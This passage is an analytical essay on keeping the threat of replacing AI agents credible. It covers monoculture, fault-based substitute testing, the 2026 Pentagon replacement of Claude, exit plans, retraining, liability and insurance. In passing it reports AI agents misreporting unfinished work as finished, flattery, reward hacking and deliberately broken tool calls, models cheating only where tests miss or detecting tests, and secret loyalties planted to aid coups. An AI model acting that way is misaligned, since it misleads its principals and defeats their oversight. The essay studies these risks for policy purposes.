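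Interests can also diverge inside a firm. A manager whose bonus depends on finished projects may be content with an agent that reports everything as finished. Similarly, the users who rewarded GPT-4o's flattery enjoyed it, even though it was a fault. In both cases, the person choosing the agent is not looking for the most honest one, and a wider choice of vendors makes a dishonest one easier to find.

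## What would keep the threat of replacement credible?

Some proposals for keeping the threat credible would give principals a choice of agents that behave differently from one another. Others would make switching easier, which helps only if there is a better agent to switch to.

### Why firms crowd onto one system

The most familiar proposal is to buy from several vendors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms may not do this on their own, even when all of them would gain. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each ranks the applicants with its own interviewer or with software that both firms can use. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the software, they share one ranking. The paper proves that the software can be the better choice for each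 firm whatever the other does, and still leave the two firms with worse hires overall than if both had used their own interviewers.

Suppose there are three applicants, two strong and one weak. Each interviewer ranks the weak applicant first 30% of the time and last otherwise, and the two interviewers' mistakes are independent. The software never ranks the weak applicant first, but ranks them second 56% of the time. The table shows how often a firm hires the weak applicant.

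| | Rival uses an interviewer | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an interviewer | 25.5% | 30% |
| Firm uses the software | 9.8% | 28% |

Each firm does better with the software whichever method its rival uses, so both use it. Each then hires the weak applicant 28% of the time, compared with 25.5% if both had kept their interviewers. With the software, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up on a list its rival has already used, instead of the fresh opinion an interviewer would have given.

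The loss in this example is small, since the two firms together make about 3% fewer strong hires. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight limit on how much this kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models.

AI agents also differ from applicants because any number of firms can use the same model at once. But a firm choosing an agent has just as little reason to consider how its choice affects other firms. By picking the most popular agent, it increases the damage that one fault could do across the economy, and it takes revenue from vendors that other firms might one day need as substitutes.

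### Choosing a substitute by its faults

A second vendor protects a single firm against an outage, a price rise or a dispute with the first vendor. It protects against a fault in the first vendor's agent only if the second vendor's agent doesn't share it, and models from different vendors often make the same mistakes. A firm should therefore choose its standby agent based on measured faults rather than brand.

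A firm could start by testing possible substitutes on the jobs its present agent got wrong. Suppose the agent failed 40 of 400 jobs. A rival vendor's agent fails 30 of those 40 and 5 of the other 360. A newer version from the present vendor fails 8 of the 40 and 20 of the others. The newer version is the better substitute, even though it comes from the same vendor, because it makes fewer mistakes in total (28 against 35) and repeats far fewer of the old ones. The firm should also rerun the present agent on the 40 jobs it failed. If it now gets 15 of them right by luck, a candidate that gets 15 right has shown no improvement.

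However, a newer version from the same vendor does not help if the firm has to leave that vendor. Some firms will also need a standby from another source, and will have to pay to test and maintain both.

Governments have a further reason to use several developers. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a small group could use AI to seize power. One danger is a secret loyalty, where someone has trained a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve its users. The report recommends that governments source AI for the military and other state work from several developers, so that one compromised model can't control everything. This protection fails if the developers' models were built from the same compromised model, or if one of them learned the loyalty from another's outputs. The report also recommends that developers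 audit models and their training data for secret loyalties, which would help in those cases.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense publicly dismissed Anthropic, an AI vendor. Anthropic's Claude had been the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

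The next day, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed agencies such as the Department a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

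No substitute for Claude was fully ready when the Pentagon decided to phase it out. Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that xAI had just agreed to provide Grok for classified work, but that Grok might not be a like-for-like replacement. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Even so, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

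Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A BBC report from early October, carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), found that the Department had stopped using Claude. The replacement had taken about seven months.

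In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the defence contractor Palantir said that installing another model was the easy part. The Pentagon also had to pass the new models through security reviews, disconnect Claude from each system and retrain its staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. That risk comes with switching to an agent that behaves differently.

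The dispute was mainly about the vendor's terms. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The model's conduct played a smaller part. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

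The Department was therefore replacing a vendor to get different terms, with little evidence about whether the new agents would be more faithful. The difference in terms also narrowed. Scientific American reports that after a backlash, OpenAI added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

The courts disagreed about the designation. In August, Lin ruled it illegal under one law and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the Department was free to choose another vendor. In September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

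A dismissal can deter other vendors even if it brings in no better agent. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Department made its threat credible by accepting a long and awkward transition that few firms could tolerate.

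A credible threat of replacement pushes developers towards whatever the buyer wants, which may not be better conduct. Davidson and his co-authors advise developers to make sure their government contracts include rules against helping with coups. A government that can easily replace any developer can also refuse such rules. Using several developers therefore protects the public against a disloyal developer but gives each one less power to resist a disloyal government. Rules that bind every developer would avoid this conflict if the government didn't control the rules.

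Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. His account isn't neutral, because he had led the negotiations against Anthropic. Neither speed nor popularity shows how often a model cheats.

### Private tests

A firm with several candidates still has to tell them apart. Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, so a firm might keep a private set of jobs that have known answers and include opportunities to cheat. The Department did somewhat similar testing with Claude. According to Lin's order, the Department and outside cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, using prompts that resembled real work. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests and could not see the Department's prompts to Claude.

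Most customers can't keep their tests fully private, because testing a closed model through the vendor's own service sends the vendor the test questions. A customer can forbid the vendor to train on those questions, or it can write new ones for each round of testing, which costs more.

Even a good private test can miss rare faults. A model that cheats in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without cheating. If it cheats in 0.1% of situations, the firm needs about 3,000 tests to reduce the chance of missing the cheating to 5%. The test also fails if the model can detect that it is being tested.

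This limit came up in the Pentagon case. ABC News reports that government lawyers said AI models were too enormous and opaque for the Department to evaluate as it would hardware. Lin replied that the government had not explained in its record why testing would fail to find hidden biases. Both are partly right, because a few hundred tests can show which of two agents skips a check more often, but they can't rule out sabotage that a model would commit only in one unusual situation.

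### Exit plans, rehearsals and old versions

Financial regulators already require some firms to plan for losing a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that uses an outside computing service for a critical or important function must have an exit plan, test it and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and, before signing a contract, consider whether the provider would be hard to replace.

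American federal rules are more scattered. A long-standing contract clause lets an agency require up to 90 days of help from an outgoing contractor. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to guard against depending on a single AI vendor, for instance by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere. Those instructions exempt national security systems, so they would not have covered Claude's classified work.

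Exit plans take staff time to write and test, and they may depend on help from the vendor that is losing the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered such help to the Department, but a bankrupt vendor might have no staff left to provide it. The plans reduce only the switching cost. A bank could have a well-tested plan for moving between two vendors whose agents both hide failed transactions. Regulators could check for this by asking the bank to show how the alternative did on the jobs the current agent failed.

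A firm can also rehearse the switch by giving a standby agent some of its real work, perhaps for one week every quarter. Staff then learn the standby's habits, and the firm finds permissions the standby lacks and instructions that suit only the current agent. Suppose an unrehearsed switch would cost 8,000, a rehearsed one would cost 2,000, and the rehearsals cost 1,000 a year. The 6,000 saved on each switch would by itself cover the rehearsals if the firm expects to switch at least once every six years. Rehearsals can also make the threat of leaving more believable to the vendor. They fail if they cover only easy work, or if the vendor changes the standby model between rehearsals.

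An old version of the present model is the easiest standby, because the firm already knows how it behaves. Lin found that Anthropic can't change or shut down a copy of Claude once it runs on the Department's systems. Firms that download an open-weight model have the same protection, but a customer of a closed service usually loses an old version when the vendor retires it. Going back to an old version helps only with faults introduced since then, and the old version falls further behind each year. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court said the Department couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

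### Paying for developers who train differently

Governments could fund a developer whose raters, practice tasks and reward checks differ from those of the leading companies. The argument for public money follows from the monoculture model. Every buyer benefits if a different agent exists, even buyers that never use it, but each would rather let someone else pay.

The cost depends on how much of the training has to be different. Pretraining a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. Changing the post-training of an existing open-weight model is far cheaper, but as with in-house training, the result may keep some of the original model's behavior.

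The money would be wasted if the new developer copied a leading model's answers or used the same suppliers. It would also do little good if the new agent were too weak for any firm to switch to. And a funded outsider may gradually adopt its rivals' methods, as the investor-paid rating agencies did when they began charging issuers. A government could guard against some of this by paying for results, for example by offering a prize for an agent that honestly completes jobs on which all the leading agents cheat, and keeping the jobs secret. If the fault came from something all large models have in common, nobody would win, but the government would have spent little.

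### Correcting an agent instead of replacing it

A principal may not need a substitute if it can correct the agent it has. An owner whose bookkeeper enters some invoices twice will usually show him how to avoid it before she considers firing him. Correction is even more attractive with AI, because one repaired version can replace every faulty copy. Similarity between vendors also becomes useful, because a repair that works for one vendor's model has a good chance of working for others that learned the same fault from similar training.

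Correcting an agent can limit agency loss even when dismissing it can't. Suppose the present agent causes a loss of 9,000 a year, every substitute would cause the same loss, and switching costs 1,000. The ceiling on the loss is then 10,000, the substitute's loss plus the switching cost. If new instructions that cost 500 to write would cut the present agent's loss to 6,000, the ceiling falls to 6,500.

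The main issue is who has the power to correct the agent. A user controls the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, so the user can stop it from deleting files or require evidence for every check it reports. Such limits can prevent harm without changing the agent's disposition, but they slow the work and protect only against faults the user has thought of.

Changing an agent's disposition usually means changing its weights, which only the vendor can do for a closed model unless it sells fine-tuning. According to Lin's order, Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. When a vendor corrects an agent by retraining, its customers therefore receive a new model, which they need to test like any other candidate.

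Two episodes in the Pentagon case show how much changing a model's behavior depends on the vendor's consent. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic treated those refusals as a problem to solve and worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The Pentagon also complained for months about Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, but Anthropic kept them because it regarded them as correct.

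Correction works partly because a vendor has more reason to listen to a customer who could leave. A customer with no substitute may have to accept whatever repair the vendor chooses.

Retraining also uses the methods that may have caused the fault. If a model learned to cheat because its reward depended on what a program could check, more training with a similar program may teach it to cheat in ways the program doesn't detect. Vendors can improve the check once they notice the cheating, as Cursor did when it found its model making broken tool calls on purpose. Retraining is least reliable for faults that neither the vendor nor its customers can detect, and replacement doesn't solve that problem either.

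### Liability and insurance

Liability can give a vendor a reason to repair a fault even when its customers have no better vendor to switch to. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 cases of harm a year at 100 each, and a repair would cost the vendor 60,000 a year. A vendor that had to pay for all the harm would save 40,000 a year by making the repair. If customers could detect and prove only half the cases, the vendor would owe 50,000, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it would not fix the fault.

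The law covers only some of this harm. The EU's new product liability rules apply to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, but only individuals can claim under them. A firm whose agent hid an invoice would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may limit the vendor's liability.

Liability can also fall on the firm that uses the agent, which would reduce the firm's temptation to look for a lenient model. For example, a lender that must compensate mistreated borrowers gains less from an agent that approves of everything it does.

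Insurers could add pressure by charging less to firms with safer agents, but shared faults make AI agents hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms use the same agent and one fault hits them together, the expected payout is still $10 million a year, but about once a century the insurer owes $1 billion.

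An insurer might exclude AI losses, which would remove the pressure it could have put on agents' conduct. Or it might charge more to firms that use the most common models, so that each firm paid for the concentration risk it added. To set that price, the insurer would need to know which base model each client's agent runs on and how often different models fail together.
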